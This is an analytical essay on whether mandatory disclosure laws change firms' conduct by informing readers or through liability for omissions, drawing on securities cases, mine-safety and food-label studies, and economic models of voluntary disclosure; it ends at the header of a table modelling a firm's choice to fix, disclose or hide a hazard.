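# Mandatory Disclosure Laws: Do They Work by Informing Readers or by Creating Liability for Omissions?

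## What disclosure laws require and how they could change conduct

A mandatory disclosure law requires a firm to publish or hand over specified information, whether or not anyone asks for it. Governments apply such laws to shares, loans, food, medicines, cars, restaurants and industrial pollution, and lately to the safety documents of companies that build the most capable AI models. These laws appeal to legislators because a new disclosure duty costs the treasury very little and firms resist it less than a rule that tells them directly how to behave, as the law professors Enriques and Gilotta (2014) note in *Disclosure and Financial Market Regulation*.

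Often, though, legislators want to change behaviour. A parliament that makes mining companies report accidents presumably wants fewer accidents. It is not obvious how a duty to publish would reduce them, and the answer depends a good deal on how the law is designed.

### The parts of a disclosure law

Every disclosure law has to settle who must speak, what they must say, to whom, and what happens if they do not.

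One example of mandatory disclosure is the share prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to people who may buy its shares. Whoever offers the shares to the public must provide it. It is long and covers the business, its finances, the risks and the rights that come with a share, though much of the content is left to the company's judgement. If the prospectus misstates an important fact or omits one that the law requires, buyers in the United States can sue.

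The warning on an American cigarette packet is much simpler than a prospectus. The legislature writes it for anyone who picks up the packet, the manufacturer must print it, and the government can penalise a manufacturer that leaves it off. Most product warnings fall between the two. The maker of a ladder or a solvent largely decides which dangers to mention, and may not learn whether it chose well until an injured customer sues.

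When a firm fails to disclose something, its liability can depend on whether the failure is a pure omission or a half-truth, because some American securities rules apply only to half-truths and others apply to both. A *pure omission* is silence on a matter that the law required the firm to disclose, as when a company never files the part of its annual report in which management must discuss known threats to revenue. A *half-truth* is an accurate statement that misleads because of what it leaves out, as when a seller mentions two new roads that may run near a property but not a third that may cut through it. Both examples come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Justice Sotomayor's opinion also gives the example of a child who eats a whole cake, which is a pure omission if he doesn't mention it to his parents and a half-truth if he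 tells them only that he had dessert.

*Materiality* is the legal test of whether a fact matters enough to a reasonable reader that a court or regulator can punish a firm for misstating it or leaving it out. Losing the firm's largest customer would normally be material, but losing one small customer among thousands would not.

A *private right of action* lets an injured person, and not only a public official, sue for breach of a law. For example, Moab Partners could sue Macquarie Infrastructure after the company's share price fell by about 41%, without waiting for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to act.

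### Two channels

A disclosure law works through the *information channel* when a firm changes its conduct because readers act on what it discloses, or because it expects them to. For example, car buyers switch to a safer model, or investors sell their shares in a company with a bad record. If managers foresee this, they improve the car or the record first.

Disclosure can inform readers without making firms behave better. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguishes "static" disclosures, which help buyers choose among the products already on sale, from "dynamic" ones, which give sellers a reason to improve their products. Let *s* be the true safety of a product and *r* the buyer's estimate of it. A static disclosure succeeds if it brings *r* closer to *s*. A dynamic disclosure succeeds if it brings ∂*r*/∂*s*, the rate at which the buyer's estimate changes with true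 safety, closer to 1. If *r* rises by only half as much as *s*, the seller gets credit for only half of any improvement and will invest too little in safety.

One of these aims can be met without the other. Buyers who have lived with mediocre products for years may judge their safety exactly right (*r* = *s*) and still fail to notice a better one, so no firm gains by producing one. Craswell also imagines an identical sodium warning on every food package, which might correct people who underrate the danger while making them less alert to differences between brands. The relevant quantity for firms' conduct is ∂*r*/∂*s*, the change in perceived safety when actual safety changes. Surveys of how much consumers know do not measure it.

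The *liability channel* is a change in a firm's conduct caused by fear of legal sanction for a false, misleading or missing statement. It can work even if nobody reads the document when it is published, as long as a plaintiff or an official might examine it later, when something has gone wrong.

Supporters of this mechanism still have to explain why it would change conduct, because a firm that fears punishment for a misstatement can make its statements true by changing its words instead. Enriques and Gilotta give the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made American companies disclose their codes of ethics and any waivers they granted to top managers. Companies responded by relaxing the codes rather than by refusing waivers, so managers had less need to ask for waivers. Liability for statements therefore changes conduct only if the truthful statement would hurt the firm, the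 firm cannot make the statement true just by rewording it, or preparing the statement brings a problem to the attention of someone with the power to fix it.

That last possibility belongs to neither channel alone. Enriques and Gilotta observe that managers who must collect and organise information may learn things they would otherwise have missed and run the company better as a result. They also warn against overstating this, since most disclosure rules require data the company already has.

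In practice, informing readers and creating liability depend on each other. Where enforcement is weak, investors discount what companies publish, and an honest company has to spend more to prove its honesty, if it can do so at all. Sanctions, in turn, work only if someone detects the falsehood or omission. Macquarie's alleged omission concerned an international cap on sulphur in shipping fuel, adopted in 2016, which threatened demand for a heavy fuel oil that one of its subsidiaries stored. Moab sued only after February 2018, when Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage. In a more severe case, managers at the energy company Enron concealed fraud until the company collapsed, despite its extensive disclosure duties and outside auditors.

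More liability can also leave readers with less information. A company that fears lawsuits may use boilerplate, standard wording that is hard to challenge and tells investors almost nothing, and may stop disclosing more than the law requires.

### Liability for the statement and liability for the harm

A firm can face a lawsuit because what it said was false or incomplete, or because its product injured someone. These are separate kinds of liability, even when they arise from the same events. Suppose a company sells a heater that catches fire. An investor who bought shares relying on a misleading report has to show that the missing fact was material. A customer whose house burned down is suing over the heater itself, may never have seen the report, and would still have a grievance if the report were accurate.

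A disclosure can still become evidence in the customer's case. If the company reported a run of overheating complaints in March and kept selling the heater until September, the report helps prove what the company knew and when. Enriques and Gilotta also see disclosure's main use in corporate governance as helping to enforce other rules, such as managers' duty of loyalty to shareholders, because most breaches would otherwise go undetected. A company that truthfully reports a contract with its chief executive's private firm commits no disclosure offence, but it gives shareholders the facts they need to challenge the contract.

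In a suit for failure to warn about a product's danger, the injury is physical, but the fault is a missing statement. A proper warning may also protect the manufacturer, which can argue that the customer knew the risk. So when a firm rewrites its labels after a wave of lawsuits, the new labels alone do not show whether it has made anything safer.

### Telling the channels apart

A typical disclosure law supplies information and creates liability on the same day, so either could explain an improvement in conduct after it passes. Three questions help separate the two explanations.

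If disclosure works by informing readers, requiring a firm to repeat public information in another document should have little effect on its conduct. The repetition could matter a great deal, however, if disclosure works through liability and the new document exposes the firm or its executives to sanctions that the old one did not.

A disclosure rule for American mines comes close to testing this. Since 2000 the federal mine-safety agency has posted inspection results, violations and injuries on its website, usually within a day of an inspection. After a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, Congress used the Dodd-Frank financial reform act to make SEC-registered mine owners repeat their serious safety citations in their financial reports. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*,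 Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared these owners' mines with mines outside the rule, before and after it took effect. Relative to the other mines, citations fell by 11%, injuries by 13% and labour productivity by about 0.9%.

Some features of the rule suggest that it worked through liability. The facts were already public, and the law added a filing that top executives had to certify. The rule also lacked the usual materiality threshold, so an owner could not defend an omission by arguing that it would not have mattered to investors. Christensen and colleagues still lean towards information, and some evidence supports them. The agency's website ranked around 54,500th among American sites, and it often listed a mine under a subsidiary whose parent company was hard to trace. The financial reports put the whole record in one place, where people who read such reports for a living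 would see it. When a company filed notice of an imminent danger order, an especially serious citation, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared on the website alone, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the business school where most of the researchers work.

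Investors, then, noticed something they had missed before. That makes the information channel credible, but it doesn't rule out certification, because no group of owners published the new filings uncertified. A clean version of this test needs information that investors already knew, since they may not have noticed information that was already public.

If disclosure laws work by informing ordinary readers, they should not change firms' conduct when hardly anyone reads the documents. Liability for omissions could still change it, because it takes only one person to read a document after something goes wrong and bring a claim over what it left out.

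It is hard to know how many people must read a disclosure, and how well they must understand it, for it to change what firms do. Craswell discusses the nutrition labels that American law has required on packaged food since 1994. In one study of 200 patients, only 22% could work out the net carbohydrates in two slices of low-carb bread from the label. Yet high-fat salad dressings, which had been losing market share slowly, began to lose it much faster in 1994. Shoppers evidently could respond to the label without fully understanding it, just as car buyers can use a fuel-economy rating without knowing how the government runs the test. (A shift in market share is partly a change in what people buy, so it is weaker evidence about manufacturers than Craswell takes it to be.) In financial markets, a few professional readers may be enough, because their trades move the price everyone else pays.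 Low readership is therefore evidence against the idea that the general public disciplines firms, but much weaker evidence against the idea that disclosure works by informing readers.

If disclosure laws work by creating liability, a change in the sanction should change conduct even when the required content stays the same. Such a change seems to have no effect if the laws work by informing readers, because readers are entitled to the same facts as before.

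The European Union has run something like this experiment, giving its member states common rules on market abuse and company transparency but leaving enforcement largely to national authorities. Enriques and Gilotta cite research finding that capital markets benefited more where regulation was already good and the new rules were strictly enforced, and less or not at all where enforcement was weak. Sanctions therefore matter, but they may work partly through readers, who have more reason to trust a statement when the penalty for lying is heavier. A firm may then behave better because readers have started to believe what it publishes. The text can also become more candid or more boilerplate, even though the legal requirement stays the same. Countries with strict regulators also differ from the rest in other ways.

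Every such comparison faces some common obstacles. Legislators rarely require disclosure until the public is already worried, and that worry alone may change how firms behave. Other rules often take effect at about the same time. American cars became more fuel-efficient after the government introduced fuel-economy ratings, but manufacturers also faced fleet-wide efficiency standards and a tax on the least efficient models. Voluntary disclosure makes the law's effect even harder to isolate, since the makers of efficient cars advertised their ratings well beyond the required sticker.

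Researchers can get round some of this. Christensen and colleagues checked how mines had reacted to a 2006 safety law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine, and found no difference between the groups they were comparing. That makes it less likely that public anger over Upper Big Branch explains their result. Cigarettes offer another check. During the 1950s and early 1960s, magazines or advertisements gave American smokers figures on tar and nicotine in some years but not in others. Average levels typically fell in the years with figures and stopped falling in the years without, while public concern about smoking rose more or less steadily throughout. Since nobody had to publish the figures before 1964, fear of punishment for leaving them out cannot account for the earlier declines. This is about the closest the record comes to showing the effect of information alone, though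 smokers could compare these figures at a glance, which readers cannot do with a prospectus.

If disclosure laws change conduct by informing readers, drafters should put most of their effort and political capital into the format, the comparability of the figures and the place of publication. If the laws work by creating liability for omissions, even a well-designed document will achieve little unless the law also settles who must vouch for it, which omissions count and who may sue.

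## The view that disclosure works by informing readers, and the reply that almost nobody reads

If disclosure works by informing readers, it is not obvious why a law is needed, since a seller with good news has every reason to publish it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions even sellers with bad news would reveal it. Theirs is the most far-reaching argument for what readers can achieve without a mandate, and a mandate might help where its conditions fail.

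### Why silence can count against a seller

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant selling closed boxes of apples. The merchant may print the number of apples on the box or leave the box blank, but may not lie. In a simplified version, there are four sellers, whose boxes hold 25, 50, 75 and 100 apples, and buyers will pay a dollar an apple. The buyers know the four possible quantities but cannot see inside the boxes.

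If nobody labels a box, buyers offer the average, $62.50. The sellers with 75 and 100 apples print the number on their boxes because they can then get more than that. Buyers now know that a blank box holds either 25 or 50 apples and offer $37.50, so the seller with 50 prints his number too. The only blank box left holds 25 apples, and buyers pay $25 for it with or without a label.

The result holds even without competition. Grossman's main case is a single seller who deals with each customer only once. If he states that a box holds at least six apples, customers conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have claimed seven. A seller of quality *i* can always disclose it exactly and receive its price, *p<sub>i</sub>*, so he will say something vaguer only if that brings him at least *p<sub>i</sub>*. If sellers of two different qualities made the same vague statement, buyers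 would pay a price between the two values. The better seller would then receive less than his *p<sub>i</sub>*, so he would do better to be exact. Sellers of different qualities therefore never make the same statement, and buyers can always infer the quality.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The salesman conceals facts only when this leaves the buyer at least as optimistic as the full truth would, so the buyer never underestimates the product. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is also right on average, and therefore cannot be overestimating the product either. The salesman thus gains nothing by concealing facts. In Milgrom's words, the buyer adopts "a strategy of extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

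Grossman separates laws that compel disclosure from laws against lying, and his argument makes only the disclosure laws redundant. Sellers' statements must still be true, so somebody must punish false ones or enforce the warranties that back them up. Even this account, which relies almost entirely on readers, therefore requires some liability, though not for omissions, because buyers themselves punish silence by paying less.

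### Where the argument breaks down

Disclosure often costs money. Suppose it costs $30 to have a box counted and labelled. The seller with 100 apples still labels his box, because he keeps $70, while buyers would offer only $62.50 for a blank one. The remaining blank boxes then hold 50 apples on average, so buyers offer $50 for each. The seller with 75 apples would keep only $45 by labelling, so he leaves his box blank and takes the $50. The three blank boxes therefore sell at the same price, however many apples each holds.

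A mandate would reveal all four numbers but cost the three silent sellers a total of $90. If the number of apples is fixed, most of the benefit is a fairer split between buyers of full boxes and buyers of poor ones. The case for a mandate is stronger when sellers decide how many apples to pack. A silent seller receives $50 whether he packs 25 or 75, so he will pack 25, but once every box carries a count, each extra apple earns him a dollar. Craswell calls this kind of gain dynamic.

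Some facts are impractical to prove. Grossman points out that a patient would need something like a medical education to confirm that a doctor really is the best ulcer specialist in the world. In such cases a warranty can replace disclosure. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't have to explain her record, because a client can see whether she won. Grossman shows that a fully insured buyer need not know the product's quality at all, and that a seller who offers less than full insurance reveals that his product is poor. The simplest version of the argument assumes that buyers cannot cause the breakdown themselves. Warranties are also not much use against a disease that appears thirty years later, when the manufacturer may no longer exist.

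Buyers must also know that the seller has the information. A chemical company that publishes nothing about a solvent's long-term effects may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have run the tests. If buyers can't tell which, silence no longer reveals a bad result, and the company has a reason not to test. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding, which rules out this problem. A mandate solves the problem only if it requires testing as well as publication.

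Milgrom considers a buyer with limited attention. If the salesman has ten facts and the buyer can absorb three, the salesman reports the three most flattering. A rational buyer infers that the other seven are no better than the weakest of these. He isn't fooled, but he doesn't learn how bad the seven are. He might learn more if a law fixed which three facts go on every label, provided the legislature picked the right ones.

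Real buyers may also fail to treat a seller's silence as a bad sign. In 2011 Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to post their hygiene grades online. By Grossman's reasoning, every restaurant with an A should have posted it. The economist Ginger Jin reports in The Regulatory Review that only 57.6% of inspections led to an online grade, and that 48% of the restaurants that withheld their grade had earned an A. Detailed inspection reports had been online since 2007, so a determined diner could check anyway. Even so, many owners with an A evidently saw no need to reassure diners by posting it.

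Finally, the argument depends on readers whose opinions affect the firm's income. People who live next to a factory may care more than anyone about its emissions, but they do not set the price of its products.

### Prices in the share market

In share markets, a few professional readers help set the price that everyone pays. The more accurate that price is, the better it can discipline managers. If a company announces a foolish acquisition and its shares fall, the company will find it harder to raise money, and its directors will have to explain the decision.

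Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel (1984), in *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*, used this point against the usual defence of securities law, that it protects uninformed small investors. Such investors can rely on the market price, which already reflects the work of better-informed people. Easterbrook and Fischel also thought, much as Grossman did, that a company raising money will disclose a good deal voluntarily, because investors pay less for shares in a company that withholds information.

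Easterbrook and Fischel took more seriously the argument that disclosure benefits outsiders. A retailer that publishes its profits by region helps investors value other retailers and helps those retailers decide where to open shops. Its own shareholders bear the cost and receive little of the benefit, so without a rule, retailers will publish less than investors as a whole would like. If every retailer must publish, each one's shareholders also benefit from what the others disclose. Easterbrook and Fischel still had doubts because they did not think the available evidence could settle whether the benefits of the American rules exceeded their costs.

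John Coffee (1984) made the more confident case in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System*. An analyst who discovers something about a company cannot keep others from using it once her clients start to trade, so she earns only part of what the discovery is worth, and analysts as a group do too little research. Mandatory disclosure subsidizes their research. It also reduces duplicated work. If ten analysts each spend $10,000 to estimate a figure that the company could publish for $10,000, investors ultimately pay $100,000 instead of $10,000.

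Coffee also doubted that managers would disclose enough voluntarily, because their interests sometimes differ from those of shareholders. Managers who plan to buy the company themselves, for example, want a low price and so have little reason to release good news quickly. This is a gap in the argument from silence, which depends on the seller being one person with one interest.

In both papers, the effect of mandatory disclosure depends on whether analysts and fund managers read it, and whether the mandate gives them anything they would not otherwise have had. Neither argument requires ordinary investors to read it.

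### Getting information into people's routines

Outside finance, there is usually no market price to spread one reader's knowledge to everyone else, so information has to reach more people, who are busy with other things. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen American and international disclosure policies. According to a review in The American Prospect, their cases ranged from corporate finance and mortgage lending to school performance and terrorism-threat levels. They found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

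Their explanation centres on an "action cycle", which *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of the book, describes. Users notice and understand new information and use it in their everyday choices. The organisations that disclosed it notice the change in those choices, then alter their products or practices to reduce the risk or improve performance.

A fuel-economy sticker shows how this can work. It hangs in the car window, where buyers are already choosing between models, and gives one number they can compare across cars. They don't have to form a new habit. The manufacturer already studies its sales, so it will notice if models with poor fuel economy stop selling, and it already employs engineers who can improve them. A national terrorism alert has none of these advantages, because commuters who learn that the colour-coded threat level has risen still have to get to work.

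The Transparency Policy Project, the research group that the three run at Harvard, holds that disclosure succeeds only if the information becomes part of the decision-making routines of both users and disclosers. It lists limited mental capacity, firms that game the system and a lack of real choice among the obstacles. Even if every parent in a town reads the school report card, the school has little reason to respond unless some of them can move their children or put pressure on the people who run it.

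Fung and colleagues' account makes the information view less optimistic but more useful. They predict that the same fact will change conduct in one place and do nothing in another, depending on when people receive it, what they can do with it and whether the firm is watching how they respond. This makes a disclosure law hard to design well, and the sceptics' criticism starts from that difficulty.

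### The sceptics' chain

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the most sweeping attack on disclosure laws in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure mandates, covering pawnshops, car-towing companies, dog breeders, traffic-violator schools and many others. They then surveyed existing studies of whether such mandates work. They concluded that the mandates chronically fail because success "requires an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements", not because some of the laws are badly drafted.

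The series starts with lawmakers. They have to judge correctly that a problem needs regulation and that disclosure is the best kind, decide which facts to require and how many, and write the duty down clearly. They can fail at the drafting alone. An Illinois lending statute explains how to calculate certain finance charges in one sentence of about 70 words, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider present as typical of its kind.

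The firm must then interpret the duty, assemble the data and present them well, even though it may prefer that nobody understands them. The reader must obtain the document, read it, understand it and use it to make a better choice. Readers often have poor literacy or numeracy, and they usually have many other documents to read. If there are eight such steps and each has an 80% chance of going right, independently of the rest, all eight go right about 17% of the time.

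The 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know* bases its case against mandatory disclosure mainly on how readers behave. Bubb's (2015) review, *TMI?*, highlights some of the evidence. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49 separate disclosure documents. One study found that half of patients wanted their doctor to make treatment decisions for them, and another found that employees typically spent less than an hour choosing the investments in their retirement plan. Richard Posner, one of the best-known judges in the United States, said he signed his own home-loan papers without reading them.

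Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not blame people for not reading disclosures. Reading them all would leave little time for anything else, and most of the risks they describe never happen. People also find decisions tiring and avoid them where they can. Each new disclosure takes attention from existing ones, so one that would be useful by itself can do harm when people already receive dozens of others.

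They expect little from simplification either. The annual percentage rate, a standard figure for the cost of a loan, helps a borrower compare thirty-year fixed-rate mortgages. It won't tell her whether to accept a penalty for early repayment in return for a lower rate, because that depends on whether she will refinance. Simplified forms also tend to grow longer again, since adding a disclosure is an easy response to the next scandal. In 1980, twelve years after the Truth in Lending Act, Congress passed a law to simplify loan disclosures, but legislators were hearing much the same complaints after the 2008 financial crisis.

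The length of the chain is weaker evidence against disclosure than it seems, because the steps are not independent. A legislature that requires a letter grade in a restaurant window, for example, makes all the later steps easier. The chain also describes only one reader making one decision. When one person's reading can protect others, as in a share market, the law can still work even if most people fail at every step.

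### How many people read

Most of this debate predates measurements of how many people read disclosures. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it.

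They were testing the theory that an informed minority of careful buyers can discipline sellers on behalf of everyone. A little arithmetic shows why their figures are bad for it. Let a company earn a margin *m* on each sale, let a harsh contract term save it a further *s* per sale, and let a share *a* of shoppers read the contract and walk away if the term is there. The harsh term pays if

(1 − *a*)(*m* + *s*) > *m*, which is the same as *s* > *ma*/(1 − *a*).

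If the company's margin is $20 a sale and a fifth of shoppers read the term, including it is worthwhile only if it saves the company more than $5 a sale. If two shoppers in 1,000 read it, it has to save only about four cents. The result would change if those few readers published what they found and other shoppers listened, but browsing records of this kind cannot show whether that happens.

Evidence about software licences also calls for caution because a company's own lawyers write most of the licence to protect the company. Whether people read it shows how they treat long texts when making a purchase, but is a poor guide to how they treat a number on a window sticker.

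In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald studied the server logs of EDGAR, the SEC's public database of company filings. After excluding requests by automated programs, they found that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times immediately after it appeared. They took this as a sign that most investors do not do fundamental research on the shares they buy.

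Twenty-eight requests is a surprisingly small number for a document that takes accountants and lawyers months to prepare. It undercounts readers, however, because investors can also get the report from the company's website or from commercial data services, and an automated download may feed a fund's trading model. More importantly, one of those requests may come from a fund that owns 5% of the company. A fund manager who dislikes an annual report can sell a million shares, and other traders can keep selling until the price reflects what she read, whereas a shopper who dislikes a software licence can only refuse one copy.

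The formula for software therefore doesn't apply to shares, and 28 downloads are compatible with an accurate price but don't prove that the price is accurate. If the people who downloaded the filings look up revenue and debt but skip the pages on safety, the price will reflect only revenue and debt. The mine owners' filings discussed earlier are better evidence of whether investors read about safety than any download count. Share prices fell when companies reported an imminent danger order, so somebody was reading those disclosures.

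The low readership figures rule out ordinary people studying long documents as the explanation for any success a disclosure law has had. The remaining possible explanations are short disclosures, expert readers, and firms' fear of readers or courts.

### The critics and the reply

Several critics accept much of what Ben-Shahar and Schneider report about readers but deny that this settles whether disclosure works. Craswell, who puts his agreement at "roughly 85%", objects that they never state a standard for success. Without one, any disclosure can be judged a success or a failure, depending on the standard chosen. If a disclosure helps 14% of consumers choose better, whether that counts as a failure surely depends on what the disclosure cost and how much better they chose.

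He also objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider leave voluntary disclosures out of their sample and mention the moderate successes of rating systems only in passing. He adds that studies of what consumers understand are a poor test of dynamic disclosure, since buyers can notice a better product without understanding the details.

Bubb borrows psychology's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, intuitive thinking, and argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies only to disclosures meant to assist the first kind. Other disclosures try to push people in a particular direction, so it doesn't matter that nobody studies them. This defends disclosure as a tool but stretches the idea of informing people, since an alarming enough label could also sway someone who had already judged the danger correctly. Bubb criticizes this approach too, and would test each disclosure separately,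 with no presumption for or against the method.

Jin challenges this view more directly, arguing that disclosure does not have to work through consumers at all. After Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, posted ratings of dialysis centres, patient deaths fell at the centres with bad ratings, even though the ratings did not affect overall patient numbers. When carmakers had to disclose how likely their sport utility vehicles were to roll over, they measured the risk, refined the measurements and adopted industry standards to reduce the risk. The Regulatory Review essay mentions similar responses by water suppliers and industrial polluters.

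These cases weaken the sceptics' argument without clearly confirming the information view. The dialysis centres may have feared that patients would leave, in which case readers mattered even though they never acted. The centres may equally have been embarrassed, or have learned from the ratings that something was wrong. Jin also remarks that a seller under a disclosure duty can no longer claim ignorance of a problem, which is as useful to a plaintiff's lawyer as to a customer.

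Other critics thought Ben-Shahar and Schneider had blamed the wrong thing. In *Dismissing Disclosure?*, the law professor Margaret Jane Radin points out that many mandates exist because firms abused their freedom to write their own fine print. Consumers read that fine print no better than mandated disclosures, so abolishing the mandates would leave them with only the company's version. A contributor to The Regulatory Review series similarly objects to the book's picture of the enormous iTunes contract, much of which is legal self-protection that no government required. The same writer thinks securities disclosure works better than consumer disclosure because accountants certify the figures and private lawsuits help police them.

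Another essay in The Regulatory Review calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating". Its example is Ms Castellana, a car buyer in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, who drove away believing that her loan had been approved when the sale still depended on credit approval. On this view, the problem was a law that allows such sales, and a better form would not have helped her. The essay also notes that a warning may shield a manufacturer from claims over a defective product. An unread disclosure can then leave the customer worse off than no disclosure, because she has learned nothing and lost a right to sue. Ben-Shahar and Schneider agree at least with the general principle, and write near the end of the book that disclosure alone should have no legal consequences.

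*Response to Disclosurites*, their answer to the series in The Regulatory Review, narrows the claim. They say they are attacking only rules that require one party to a transaction to give the other information for making a good decision. This excludes emissions reports to the environmental regulator and privately produced ratings and reviews. They concede that the rules they attack have had some modest successes but think the failures far outweigh them, and they want lawmakers to repeal every useless mandate, partly so that people have more attention for the disclosures that remain. In reply to Jin's praise of food labels, they cite studies in which diners ordered slightly less from menus that listed calories and then ate more between meals. They do not discuss her examples of dialysis centres and rollover ratings.

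The argument that disclosure fails because almost nobody reads it is much easier to defend when it is limited to consumers, such as borrowers and patients. A borrower given 49 documents decides alone, perhaps twice in her life, and no trader will correct the price of her mortgage if she misreads the terms. Critics also list investor protection among the areas where mandated disclosure has failed, but the evidence about borrowers and patients is much weaker support for that claim, because a shareholder who never opens the annual report still buys at a price set partly by people who have read it.

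## The view that disclosure works through liability

The low readership figures are weaker evidence against the view that disclosure works through liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer may still read a report years after its publication. Managers who expect this have a reason to make the report complete, and possibly to deal with problems before they have to describe them. The legal scholars who come closest to this view all qualify it, and they disagree about what disclosure should expose.

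### Catching promoters and questioning managers

Paul Mahoney, in *Mandatory Disclosure as a Solution to Agency Problems* (1995), asks why sellers of shares must volunteer information when sellers of most other things need only avoid lying. He thinks the rules' original aim was narrower than making share prices more accurate, the effect that Coffee, Easterbrook and Fischel had debated. In nineteenth-century England, a promoter would find a business, form a company to buy it, choose the company's first directors and sell its shares to the public. Often he was also selling the company his own property. He might buy a mine for £20,000 and then sell it to the company for £100,000 of the shareholders' money, with only the directors he had chosen to approve the deal and nobody bargaining over the price on the company's behalf.

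English judges responded by making promoters disclose their interest in such deals. Parliament largely copied the judges' solution in its first comprehensive disclosure statute, in 1900, and the American securities laws of the 1930s borrowed heavily from the English ones. Investors who know that the promoter owns the mine can refuse to buy shares or ask for an independent valuation. If they find out only after buying, they can sue him for breach of duty.

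Mahoney's account leads to different rules from an account based on accurate prices. Forecasts and current asset values help an analyst value a company, but an investor looking for disloyalty needs to know where the money went, so the price the company originally paid for an asset is more useful. The SEC has moved towards forecasts and current values, which Mahoney considers a mistake.

Mahoney's historical account only partly supports the liability view, because it concerns disclosure that helps investors discover breaches of other duties, rather than punishment for the omissions themselves. He limits his argument to deals between a company and the people who run it, and doubts that mandatory disclosure can do much about other failings, such as managers who don't work hard enough. A leaking storage tank involves no self-dealing, so his argument gives little reason to expect that a duty to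 report the leak will get it repaired.

In *Disclosure's Purpose* (2019), Hillary Sale argues more broadly that directors who have to vouch for a disclosure will question managers about it first, and may change the company's policies as a result. If a rule requires a company to describe how it manages some risk, the company may set up a system to avoid admitting that it has none. A company with nothing to report under a heading also stands out from its competitors. Sale calls this the "information-forcing-substance theory".

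If a form asks how often the board reviews safety, a board that has never done so can admit it, lie, or put safety on the agenda for its next meeting. Most boards would presumably add it to the agenda, but ten minutes a year would be enough to let them truthfully report a review, much as companies could comply with Sarbanes-Oxley by loosening their ethics codes. Sale's theory is more convincing where the form asks for something that takes substantial work to produce, such as test results, or where directors did not know about a problem and would want to fix it once they did.

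### The rules an omission can break

American law treats omissions differently depending on the document. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 applies to the registration statement, which a company files with the SEC before it sells securities to the public and which includes the prospectus. Investors who acquire those securities can sue if the statement contains a material falsehood. They can also sue if it omits a material fact that was "required to be stated therein" (a pure omission) or that was needed to keep the rest from misleading them (a half-truth).

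Merritt Fox's *Civil Liability and Mandatory Disclosure* (2009) describes the liability of the issuer, the company selling the securities, as absolute. Investors don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, and the issuer cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Its directors, top officers and underwriters (the investment banks that handle the sale) have a "due diligence" defence. They escape liability if they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document.

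This defence is the clearest case of liability making people look for problems. It protects an underwriter who asks about the storage tanks and checks the answers, but not one who chose not to ask. In a passage Fox quotes, William O. Douglas, later a Supreme Court justice, and George Bates wrote in 1933 that the Act set civil liability high so that the risk of it would bring out the truth.

Section 18(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 allowed investors to sue over false statements in annual reports and other regular filings, but courts required each plaintiff to have relied on the filed document itself. As Fox points out, the typical investor never reads that document, so section 18(a) created little liability in practice.

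Investors now usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. Courts presume that they relied on a false statement, on the theory that it distorts the price in an efficient market and so harms everyone who trades on the assumption that the price is accurate. An investor can therefore win without having read anything the company published. She still has to prove that the company made a materially false or misleading statement, that it did so deliberately or recklessly, and that she lost money when the truth came out. Carelessness isn't enough, so a manager who honestly failed to learn of a danger is safer under this rule than an issuer is under section 11.

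Rule 10b-5(b) prohibits omitting a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made" not misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners*, Moab argued that Macquarie had broken this rule by saying nothing in its reports about the coming cap on sulphur in shipping fuel. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission, one that makes no statement misleading, cannot support a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the fact. The Court contrasted the rule's wording with section 11, where Congress did create liability for leaving out required facts.

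Investors can still sue over half-truths, and over pure omissions when section 11 applies. The SEC can also act against a company that leaves required information out of its reports. The Court did not decide whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 that prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices cover pure omissions.

The decision gives companies an awkward incentive to skip a subject entirely rather than describe it vaguely. A company that writes one vague sentence about fuel rules risks a private suit over what the sentence leaves out, but if it doesn't mention the rules at all, it mainly has to worry about the SEC, unless it is selling new securities.

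### A firm with a hazard

Suppose a firm discovers a hazard in one of its products. It can fix the hazard at cost *C*. It can disclose the hazard without fixing it and lose *S* in profit on sales. Or it can hide the hazard and face damages *L* with probability *p*, an expected cost of *pL*. If it cares only about money, it chooses the option that costs the least.

Suppose the product earns $20 million and a share *r* of customers would read the disclosure and go elsewhere. The loss is then *S* = *r* × $20 million. Fixing the hazard costs $5 million, and a court would award $50 million if the firm hid the hazard and got caught.

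| Chance of paying damages (*p*) | Responsive customers (*r*) | Fix (*C*) | Disclose (*S*) | Hide (*pL*) | What the firm does |
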